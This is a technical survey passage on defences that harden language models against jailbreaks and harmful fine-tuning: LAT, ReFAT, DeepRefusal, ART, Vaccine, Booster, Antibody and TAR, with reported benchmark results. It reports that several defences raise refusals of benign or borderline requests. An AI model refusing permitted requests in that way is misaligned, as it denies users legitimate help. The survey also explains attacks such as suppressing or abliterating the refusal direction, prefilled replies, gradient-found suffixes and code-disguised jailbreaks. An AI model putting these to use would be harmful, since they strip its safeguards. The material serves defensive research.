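*Latent adversarial training* (LAT), like ordinary refusal training, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests clearly, but it does so while the model's activations are disturbed. Circuit breakers instead stop a harmful answer by changing the activations behind it. At each step of LAT, a search finds a disturbance that makes a harmful answer likely, and the weights are then updated so that the model refuses anyway. "Latent" refers to the activations inside the network, not the input text. The disturbances are applied only during training, so the finished model runs at its normal speed. LAT is an alignment-stage defence and is intended to protect against failures that the developer has not foreseen.

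### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example as it stands. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each example:

min over θ of Σ max over δᵢ of L(M(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here M is the model, θ its weights, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the desired answer and L the loss. The inner maximisation searches for the disturbance δᵢ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under this disturbance. The bound ε keeps the disturbance small. Without it, the search could change the input so much that yᵢ might no longer be the right answer.

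The method suits images because every pixel can change slightly, but text has no such small changes. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) points out that finding the best text to append to a prompt is a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions. A vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 pieces. The paper instead disturbs the input embeddings, which can change gradually, so a gradient shows which way to move them.

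LAT applies the disturbance deeper in the network. Let f be the layers up to some point and g the layers after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wrote the objective as

min over θ of Σ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Only the position of δᵢ has changed, but Casper and colleagues expected this to help against attacks that nobody has anticipated. Deeper layers represent text more abstractly, so many differently worded attacks could cause similar changes there. Searching among activations might therefore trigger a failure even if nobody has found a prompt that does. The search also reaches some activations that no real input can produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets the training go beyond failures developers can find with prompts.

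Their tests supported the idea much better for images than for text. In image classification, LAT's gain on a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and resistance to unfamiliar attacks was 68% larger than the gain from disturbing the input. In text classification, it was only 1.1% larger. They did not test jailbreaks. In some experiments with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the training strengthened a hidden trigger they had planted in the model.

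### One training step

The original version pushes the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a *targeted* version, which pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. A step begins with the weights held fixed while the search changes the disturbance to lower the *attack loss*:

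attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

The model computes both probabilities with the disturbance in place. After each move along the gradient, the search shrinks the disturbance if its length exceeds the bound. For example, if the bound is 6 and the length has reached 8, the search multiplies every number in the disturbance by 0.75. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, each with its own bound, and only at the positions of the request, not the answer.

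The disturbance then stays fixed while the weights change to lower the *defence loss*, in which the two answers have swapped places:

defence loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 95% and the harmful answer 1%. The attack loss is 4.61 + 3.00 = 7.61. The search finds a disturbance that lowers the refusal to 30% and raises the harmful answer to 60%, which reduces the attack loss to 0.87. Under this disturbance, the defence loss is 1.20 + 0.92 = 2.12. If training then raises the refusal to 90% and lowers the harmful answer to 5% under the same disturbance, the defence loss falls to 0.16. The next step needs a new disturbance because the old one no longer works.

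A third loss, computed without any disturbance, preserves the model's ordinary behaviour on harmless conversations. For Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning on good answers. For Llama-3, they penalised any departure from the original model's word probabilities, which generally worked better. A run can be short. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one with 16 search moves per disturbance and 500 training steps.

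### The 2024 results for the targeted version

The table shows the results of Sheshadri and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged the answers using the StrongREJECT criteria.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompts refined by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of the answer supplied by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
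| Text found by gradient search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus gradient search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The model in the last column was trained against disturbed embeddings as well as disturbed deeper activations, so the table does not isolate the effect of LAT. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, training against disturbed embeddings alone reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, which left little room for the deeper disturbances to improve on. An untargeted version did about as well against some attacks on Llama-3, but much worse against gradient search and supplied openings.

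Latent adversarial training needed nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2, an earlier defence that searches for text attacks during training, needed 6,558 times as many. On Llama-2, latent adversarial training did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. The model trained this way complied with 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 93.8% for the R2D2 model and 97.6% for the original.

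Later tests found larger side effects and clearer gaps in protection. Xie and colleagues reported in 2025 that LAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems from 75.4 to 60.4. The model almost completely resisted gradient search and attacks that supplied the opening of its reply, but harmful requests written as programming tasks still succeeded 49.2% of the time. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained three older models with targeted LAT and measured how often they refused the borderline requests in OR-Bench. Over-refusal rose from 10.0% to 38.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 5.6% to 21.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 1.2% to 4.7% on Mistral-7B. The near-perfect compliance reported in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how models trained with LAT handle borderline requests.

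LAT also gave some protection against further training. Sheshadri and colleagues first trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then trained them repeatedly on two examples of that knowledge. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in models trained with it. Vaccine, discussed next, uses disturbances meant to imitate fine-tuning.

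### Practising without the refusal signal

Much of a chat model's refusal behaviour depends on a single direction in its activations, the *refusal signal*. Someone who can alter the model's internals can suppress this signal, which tends to make the model comply with harmful requests.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) against general disturbances does little to protect a model when an attacker suppresses its refusal signal. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, suppressed this signal in three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The original model still refused 20.4% of requests and the LAT model 16.9%, a difference within the margin of error, while a model trained on disturbed embeddings refused 38.1%. LAT had concentrated the signal in fewer dimensions, which may make it easier to isolate. With targeted LAT on Llama-3-8B,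 Xie and colleagues found that suppressing the signal succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% without LAT.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when its refusal signal is suppressed. ReFAT suppresses the signal on a random share of the harmful examples and leaves it intact on the harmless ones. The disturbance is known in advance, so the method needs no inner search, though it re-estimates the signal every four steps as the weights change. By the paper's count, ReFAT needs 2.5 passes through the model, compared with 22 for LAT and 2,572 for R2D2.

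| Llama-3-8B | Original | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 10.4% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Text found by gradient search | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Prompts refined by another language model | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Refusal signal suppressed | 53.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 63.8 | 65.2 |

ReFAT was clearly better than LAT only against refined prompts and against the kind of disturbance used in its own training. The comparison is also loose, because Yu and colleagues used the LAT developers' released model, which was trained on different data. ReFAT's main advantage is that it provides roughly similar protection with about a ninth of the computation.

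Xie and colleagues developed *DeepRefusal*, a more varied form of this training. It suppresses the signal at random layers and at random positions in both the request and the answer. It also trains the model to refuse after an answer has begun harmfully. The method selects each layer with probability p, then selects each position within a chosen layer with the same probability. At p = 0.5, it therefore suppresses the signal in about a quarter of all combinations of layer and position. The table shows how p affected Llama-3-8B.

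| p | Attack success, signal suppressed | Attack success, gradient search | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 34.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Protection against losing the signal appears suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5. Beyond that, more practice mostly adds needless refusals. At 0.5, the model's MMLU score barely changed, but its MT-Bench conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. The defence was weaker on Llama-2-7B, where suppressing the signal still worked 36.9% of the time.

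Xie and colleagues estimate the signal once, before training, whereas ReFAT keeps updating it during training. When Xie and colleagues tried updating it too, attacks that suppressed the signal succeeded 75.8% of the time. ReFAT's own result of 10.4% shows that updating can work, so other details of the training probably explain the difference.

### Abliteration-Resistant Tuning

Anyone with an open-weight model can permanently remove its refusal signal by editing the weights, which is called *abliteration*. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried this on models protected by SEAM or TAR, two defences against harmful fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on the BeaverTails benchmark rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. A request counted as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked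 on it. The defences were designed to make retraining difficult, but the models already contained the harmful knowledge, so an attacker didn't need to retrain them.

*Abliteration-Resistant Tuning* (ART) adds this attack to the training loop. At each step it simulates the removal at every layer and picks the layer where removal makes harmful text most likely. It then computes the update that would make that text less likely in the altered model and applies it to the original weights. ReFAT and DeepRefusal teach a model to refuse without the signal, whereas ART directly lowers the probability of the harmful text.

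The summary of the paper says that ART reduces success rates "by 10%-20%". These are percentage points of attack success, as scored by an automatic judge. The individual results vary much more than that range suggests:

| Attack success after abliteration, BeaverTails | Without ART | With ART | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 93% | 49% | 44 |
| Gemma-3-1B with SEAM | 80% | 64% | 16 |
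| Gemma-3-1B with TAR | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 65% | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with SEAM | 98% | 78% | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TAR | 83% | 67% | 16 |

Even with ART, an attacker with the weights still succeeds on about half to three quarters of requests. TAR's attack success rate without ART is 83% here, compared with 26% in the main comparison on the same model and benchmark, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up. Against fine-tuning, ART alone did not reduce attack success, which stayed at about 77%. Adding ART to TAR lowered the fine-tuning success rate from 50.4% to 43.0%.

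Gemma's refusals of ordinary, harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%. Kuo and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest, but 11% is high for requests that do not look suspicious. Refusals rose from 3% to 9% with SEAM but fell from 13.5% to 5% with TAR.

### How closely disturbances resemble real attacks

All these methods except ART aim to stop jailbreaks by training the model against bounded disturbances of its activations instead of against jailbreaks themselves. They assume that such a disturbance resembles what a real attack does to the model. The most direct evidence for this assumption is that the training works on attacks it never included, such as the refined prompts and gradient searches in the 2024 experiments.

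Yu and colleagues looked for a mechanism to explain this. They measured how successful prompts from four kinds of attack shifted the activations of three models. All four kinds moved the activations away from the refusal signal, far more consistently than chance would predict. When the researchers restored the signal to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working and the models wrote as well as before.

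This second result is weaker evidence than it appears. Xie and colleagues select their refusal signal partly because adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring the signal could block an attack that had worked in some other way. Yu and colleagues also argue that suppressing the signal is close to the worst possible disturbance, because in the last few layers it ranked near the top when compared with 99 random disturbances. But random disturbances are easy to beat when there are thousands of dimensions, and a proper search could find a more damaging one.

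There is also evidence that disturbances can differ from anything an attacker could type. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) matched disturbed embeddings to the nearest words in the vocabulary and often recovered the original words, even though the model's internal representations had changed substantially. Training on such cases may defend the model against states that no prompt can cause.

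*SecPO* (2026) compared training on text attacks with training on disturbed embeddings as defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model has to process. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of text attacks, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after six versions of training on disturbed embeddings, so the researchers went back to text. Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, but the result shows that training on disturbed embeddings, which takes less computation, can be less effective than training on text. *MixAT* (2025) trains on both.

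Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of variety. Earlier methods use one disturbance at a time, which mostly makes the model comply in a straightforward way, whereas real jailbreaks may involve role-play, other languages or code. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, an attack that disguises requests as code had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.23 against the original model. Targeted LAT, ReFAT and DeepRefusal lowered it only to between 0.19 and 0.20, though all three worked much better against requests in other languages. DeepRefusal had almost entirely stopped a different code-based attack on Llama-3 in tests by Xie and colleagues, so a defence that works against one disguise may not work against a similar one.

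Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no target answer. It searches for many disturbances of an early layer at once, favouring those that cause large changes in a later layer and differ from one another. Some of these disturbances made the model answer in code or in another language, although nobody had asked for either. Training against them lowered the code attack's score to 0.06. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was 12.5%, lower than with the earlier methods but more than twice the original model's 5.6%.

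Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since training on the 64 most dissimilar disturbances protected Qwen as well as training on all 512. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a vector to the activations produces only states close to those the model already occupies, and an unfamiliar attack may push it further away.

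## Vaccine: safety training that expects the activations to drift

Vaccine uses the same min-max idea as latent adversarial training, but it prepares a model for later fine-tuning instead of jailbreaks. During alignment, the provider of a fine-tuning service trains the model to refuse harmful requests while disturbing its activations, in the hope that a customer's harmful data will then disturb them less. The method needs harmful requests paired with safe answers, but no knowledge of the customer's data.

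### Harmful embedding drift

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) began *Vaccine* by measuring how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's activations. They took a version of Llama-2-7B with no earlier safety training and trained it on 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST2 dataset), mixing in a varying share of harmful examples. Before and after this fine-tuning, they ran the same safety data through the model and recorded the output of every attention layer. The *embedding drift*, the straight-line distance between the two recordings, grew with the share of harmful examples, and so did the model's loss on the safety data. They named this effect *harmful embedding drift*.

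Vaccine's summary calls activation drift "a probable cause" of the lost safety, but its introduction calls it the fundamental reason. The paper's analysis offers only a conjecture, based on drift and harmful answers rising together.

The measurements show a correlation. Some drift is unavoidable, because fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW, so an input x produces Wx + ΔWx instead of Wx. The model's answers depend on its activations, so it could hardly lose its refusals without some drift. It is unclear whether the size of the drift matters or only its direction, since a large shift unrelated to refusal might do no harm. A causal test could put the old activations back into the fine-tuned model and check whether the refusals return, much as Yu and colleagues restored the refusal signal during jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues report no such test, but they found that the drift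 began to climb at about the same training step as the loss on the safety data, and that Vaccine reduced both. This fits a causal account, but Vaccine could also have protected the model in some other way.

### The worst disturbance for each layer

Vaccine looks for weights that keep the loss on safe answers low under the worst disturbance of a limited size:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε)

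w denotes the weights, xᵢ a harmful request, yᵢ its safe answer, N the number of examples and L the loss. The disturbance ε has one part for each layer, and layer l outputs its usual activation plus εₗ. The bound ρ limits the combined size of the parts, so a larger disturbance in one layer leaves less for the others.

For small disturbances, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

disturbed loss ≈ original loss + Σ εₗ · gₗ

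The vector gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations of layer l. The original loss doesn't depend on ε, so the search only has to make the sum as large as possible. Let g be all the gradients joined end to end. The sum is then ε · g, which can never exceed ‖ε‖ ‖g‖ and therefore never exceeds ρ‖g‖. It reaches this limit when ε points in the same direction as g and has length ρ, which gives the best disturbance for each layer:

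εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖

Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have norms 3 and 4, and ρ is 2. The norm of both gradients together is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the disturbances have sizes 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. Their combined norm is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2, the maximum allowed. To first order, they raise the loss by 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. A disturbance of size 2 to the more sensitive layer alone would raise it by only 2 × 4 = 8.

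Each training step takes two forward and backward passes. The first computes the gradients gₗ on a batch of safety data. The second runs the same batch with the disturbances added and computes the gradient for updating the weights. The second pass roughly doubled the time per step on Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, but raised memory use only from 38.45 to 38.57 gigabytes. Finding a disturbance still takes much less computation than in latent adversarial training, which can take 16 moves where Vaccine takes one.

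Disturbances that follow the gradient worked clearly better than random noise in tests by Huang and colleagues. One version with random noise had a harmful score (the share of answers classified as unsafe) of 56.0% and an accuracy of 73.8% on the customer's task. A gradient-based disturbance with ρ = 2 had a harmful score of 49.0% and an accuracy of 93.6%.

A larger ρ gives more protection but lowers task accuracy. Raising it from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% and task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. With the larger disturbance, the model learned its safety data slightly less well but forgot much less of it during fine-tuning. Its loss on that data was higher when fine-tuning began (0.0077 against 0.0040) but much lower when it ended (0.0089 against 0.0437).

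### The 2024 results

In the main experiment, the customer's file held 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2, and the researchers tested the fine-tuned model on 500 harmful requests. They used LoRA for both the safety training and the customer's fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the data | Harmful score, ordinary safety training | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary safety training | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
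|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8 percentage points, but it also lowered task accuracy by up to 1.8 points. Its advantage on the harmful score shrank to 3.4 points when a fifth of the data was harmful. Huang and colleagues argue that datasets with this much harmful data are less common because a provider can spot them more easily.

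The protected model still answered more than 40% of harmful requests unsafely, but the attack caused little of this. The model's harmful score was already 43.8% before any customer fine-tuning, so the initial safety training was weak. Vaccine also led by 6.2 points when the customer's data was entirely clean. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore come from better safety training in general, and only a few points from resistance to harmful data.

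The gains varied between tasks. Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 67.8% to 54.0% on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, but only from 68.4% to 65.0% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method for reducing forgetting, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier training. On SST2 it held the harmful score at 50.6% regardless of the share of harmful data. This was lower than Vaccine's score when 20% of the data was harmful, but task accuracy fell to between 80.6% and 88.6%.

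Some of the differences in harmful score are probably noise. To save time, Huang and colleagues tried searching for a disturbance only once every 100 steps, which gave a harmful score of 51.0%, compared with 50.4% for full Vaccine and 59.2% for ordinary safety training. Searching once every 10,000 steps still gave 53.2%, although that version disturbed the model only twice in 20,000 steps (50 rounds of 2,000 examples, in batches of five). Two disturbed steps seem unlikely to provide two thirds of the benefit. With 500 test requests, chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by two points in either direction.

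The harmful score can mislead. A model with no safety training scored only 34.2% after fine-tuning on clean SST2 data, lower than either model in the table, because it had learned to reply in single words. The classifier rated a one-word reply to a question about making counterfeit money as harmless. Huang and colleagues dispute Qi and colleagues' conclusion that benign fine-tuning damages safety in every case. They argue that the effect depends on the model and the dataset.

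### Disturbing fewer layers

Vaccine disturbs every layer, while *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested disturbing only the earlier layers of Llama-2-7B, which has 32. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6%, with about 20 layers disturbed, and rose to 23.75% with all of them disturbed. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful answers, so the researchers took gradient size as a sign of how much a layer matters for safety.

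Their method, T-Vaccine, regularly measures the norm sₗ of each layer's gradient on a batch of harmful answers and turns the norms into probabilities:

pₗ = sₗ / (sum of s over all layers)

At every training step, T-Vaccine draws a few layers at random, eight in the main experiments, with probabilities in proportion to their norms. Three layers with norms of 1, 3 and 4 would have probabilities of 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. T-Vaccine disturbs and trains only the drawn layers and freezes the rest. Unlike Vaccine, it needs some harmful answers, and Liu and colleagues used 200.

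When 10% of the SST2 data was harmful, the harmful score was 30.9% after ordinary safety training, 23.8% with Vaccine and 15.0% with T-Vaccine. When 40% was harmful, the scores were 79.2%, 59.9% and 48.3%. T-Vaccine's task accuracy was about the same as Vaccine's and roughly 2.5 points lower than with ordinary training. These results are better evidence of resistance to harmful data than the original ones, because the starting model was much safer. After fine-tuning on clean data, the model with ordinary safety training scored 1.0%, which also supports the view that a narrow harmless task need not damage safety.

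The score of 15.0% is nearly the same as the 14.6% from disturbing about 20 fixed layers, so most of the extra protection probably comes from leaving the last layers alone, while the random draws mainly save memory. Memory use fell from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, which lets a provider train a model with seven billion weights on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. T-Vaccine had little room to improve on Qwen2-7B, where its harmful score was 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for ordinary safety training.

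### Flattening the loss on harmful answers

In *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the group behind Vaccine later offered a second explanation of how fine-tuning breaks safety. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B either on harmful answers alone or on SST2 alone. Training on harmful answers quickly lowered the model's loss on unseen harmful answers and raised its harmful score. Training on SST2 slightly raised that loss and hardly affected the harmful score. The researchers blame *harmful perturbation*, a step along the gradient of harmful data. This is compatible with the earlier explanation, since such a step changes the weights and so shifts the activations. But it suggests a different remedy, because a provider with its own harmful data can simulate the step in advance.

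Booster minimises this loss during safety training:

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)]

Here f is the loss on safe answers, h the loss on harmful answers, α the length of the simulated step and λ a constant. The bracket measures how much one harmful step would lower the harmful loss. If the step lowered that loss from 2.0 to 1.4, the bracket would be 0.6, and with λ = 5 it would add 3.0 to the total. If training changed the model so that the same step lowered the loss only to 1.9, the bracket would add 0.5. For a short step, the bracket is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖. Booster therefore moves the model towards a region where the harmful loss is almost flat, so harmful examples produce only small gradients.

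An exact gradient of the bracket would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Booster leaves them out and uses the difference between two ordinary gradients:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (∇f(w) + λ [∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)])

Here w′ denotes the weights after the simulated step. The method needs three passes per training step, one for each gradient. Safety training with it took 1.86 hours, compared with 1.06 for Vaccine and 0.54 for ordinary safety training, though a provider only has to do it once.

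With 1,000 SST2 examples, a fifth of them harmful, the harmful score was 61.7% after ordinary safety training, 55.2% with Vaccine and 25.5% with Booster, and Booster's task accuracy was at least as good as the others'. With 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, the scores were 75.3%, 73.8% and 50.9%, so Vaccine barely helped, but Booster still cut the score by about a third. Booster also reduced accuracy less than Vaccine did before any customer fine-tuning. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on GSM8K was 13.8% after ordinary safety training, 13.4% with Booster and 9.5% with Vaccine.

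Booster did much worse on AlpacaEval, where its harmful score was 36.7%, only four points below the 40.7% for ordinary safety training. This matters because more customers want a model that follows open-ended instructions than one that labels film reviews.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. With λ = 20 the harmful score on SST2 was 5.2%, but with λ = 100 it was 77.2%, far worse than no defence. Using fifty harmful examples gave a score of 5.1%, while using twenty gave 54.0%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings differ between tasks, and that a provider has to choose them before knowing customers' tasks.

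Ordinary safety training raised the loss on harmful answers from about 1.6 to 3.9, but Booster raised it only to 1.7, a difference the researchers could not fully explain. The Booster model refuses harmful requests, yet it assigns the text of a harmful answer almost the same probability as it did before safety training. This might leave it open to a jailbreak that supplies the start of the answer, although the experiments did not include jailbreaks.

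*Antibody* (March 2026) arrives at almost the same training rule from the idea of a flat region. It defines the *sharpness* of the harmful loss as the gap between its current value and its lowest value within a small distance of the current weights. It estimates that lowest value with a single step, so the sharpness becomes Booster's bracket. The main change is that λ varies during training:

λₜ = max(0, ξ − (s · g) / ‖s‖²)

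Here g is the gradient of the loss on safe answers, s is the gradient of the sharpness, and ξ is a constant set to 5. If s has length 1 and s · g is 2, then λₜ is 3. If s · g is 6, then λₜ is 0, because the ordinary safety step already flattens the harmful loss enough. After this training, harmful examples produced smaller gradients than harmless ones at the start of fine-tuning.

### Weighting the customer's examples

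Small gradients can still add up over many steps, so Antibody acts again during the customer's fine-tuning. It scores each example by comparing the probability of the customer's answer y with that of a standard refusal:

r = log [P(y | x) / P(refusal | x)]

Antibody then weights each example in a batch in proportion to eʳ, with the weights adding up to 1. In a batch with one harmless example scoring 2 and one harmful example scoring −1, the weights would be about 95% and 5%. The model's own safety training acts as the filter, so the provider never has to decide which examples to discard. The filter would fail if the model began to prefer harmful answers during fine-tuning. During the earlier safety training, Antibody therefore adds a term that teaches the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step.

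A test on GSM8K data with a harmful share of 20% shows how much each part of Antibody contributes. Ordinary safety training gave a harmful score of 23.9%. The flat region lowered it to 13.0%, weighting the examples to 4.4%, and the extra refusal term to 1.2%. Booster scored 9.1% in the same test, better than the flat region alone, so Antibody's lead depends on controlling the customer's training. That control lengthened each fine-tuning job from 0.26 hours to 0.46.

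Lisa, an earlier fine-tuning-stage defence, uses that control to alternate between the customer's data and safety data instead of weighting. Booster followed by Lisa had a worse average harmful score than Antibody on Llama-2-7B (1.8% against 1.3%) but a better one on Gemma-2-9B (2.7% against 4.7%).

### A retest on separate data

*Antibody* points out that the dataset used in the Booster experiments repeated some of the same material in the safety training, the attack and the test. It compares the defences again using three new sets with no overlap. The table shows harmful scores on Llama-2-7B when a fifth of the customer's data was harmful.

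| Customer's task | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 36.3% | 44.2% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 34.6% | 39.7% | 15.9% | 1.2% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.9% | 23.6% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) | 39.5% | 55.9% | 36.9% | 24.2% |

Vaccine was worse than ordinary safety training on three of the four tasks. Including tests on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B at this harmful share, it was worse in seven of ten combinations of model and task. It still helped when harmful data was scarce. On GSM8K, it lowered the score from 10.7% to 7.2% at a harmful share of 5%, but the benefit was gone at 15%. The original experiments also showed the benefit declining at higher shares. A rival method's developers ran this comparison and gave Vaccine 20 rounds of safety training instead of the 50 its own developers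 used, so a better-tuned Vaccine might have done somewhat better.

Antibody was by far the strongest on the three narrow tasks, but on open-ended instructions it still let through 24.2% of harmful requests. Its score on the open-ended task was also lower than ordinary training's, 58.1% against 61.4%.

The main experiments with these four defences all used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the customer's training. Huang and colleagues chose a low rate for Vaccine because a higher one made the harmful data more damaging without improving task accuracy. Antibody's harmful score began to rise sharply at 0.0001. A fine-tuning service can fix the rate at a safe value, but someone who holds the weights can raise it and skip Antibody's weighting. The experiments also used LoRA throughout, and it is unclear how well the defences would work under full-parameter fine-tuning or against an attacker who tunes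 the settings to defeat them.

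## TAR and Patcher: training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

TAR and Patcher are alignment-stage defences for open-weight models, whose developers cannot control later fine-tuning. Both simulate fine-tuning attacks on the model during its safety training and adjust the original weights so that the model would still be safe after such an attack. Booster does something similar but simulates only one step, while TAR simulates 64 and Patcher 300.

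Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that attackers can see the released weights before deciding how long to train. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to consider the whole range of modified models that others might make from theirs, and calls tamper resistance one of the central open technical challenges. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tests under tampering.

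*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. TAR is designed to resist an attacker who has full access to the weights but limited compute, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. It is not meant to stop someone with enough compute to pre-train a model, because they could build one without safeguards.

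### TAR's inner and outer loops

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In one set of experiments the model refuses harmful requests, and in another it has lost specialist knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The second phase of training then minimises

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here θ denotes the original weights and attack(θ) the weights after a simulated attack. The *tamper-resistance loss* L_TR is low if the attacked model is still safe, and it is averaged over several kinds of attack. L_retain measures damage to ordinary abilities, and the two constants λ weight the two losses.

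Each attack is an *inner loop*. TAR copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for up to 64 steps on the material the safeguard should block. It measures the tamper-resistance loss at intervals, for example every fourth step, so that the defence also covers shorter attacks. The *outer loop* uses the results to update the original weights. TAR then discards the copy and attacks the updated model.

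An exact update would have to account for how changing the original weights alters every step of the attack, which requires second derivatives for all 64 steps. Like Booster, TAR avoids these by taking a *first-order shortcut*. It treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

A model with a single weight illustrates what the shortcut leaves out. Suppose the attacker's loss has a curvature of 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each attack step then multiplies the effect of a change in the starting weight by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. After five steps, a change of 1 in the starting weight changes the final weight by about 0.33, so the exact gradient is about a third of the one TAR uses. The shortcut affects only the size of the update here, but in a model with billions of weights it can also change the update's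 direction, because changes shrink more in some directions than in others.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. An earlier method simply raised the attacker's loss, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that the loss then rose sharply for only the first few attack steps and stayed low afterwards. For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximise the *entropy* of the attacked model's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is highest when every next word piece is equally likely. Llama-3 has 128,256 word pieces, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. Training towards this value kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

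For refusals, TAR uses the *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) loss, which falls as a preferred answer becomes more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful, so the loss is low if the model still favours the refusal after the attack.

The retain term resembles the one in circuit breakers:

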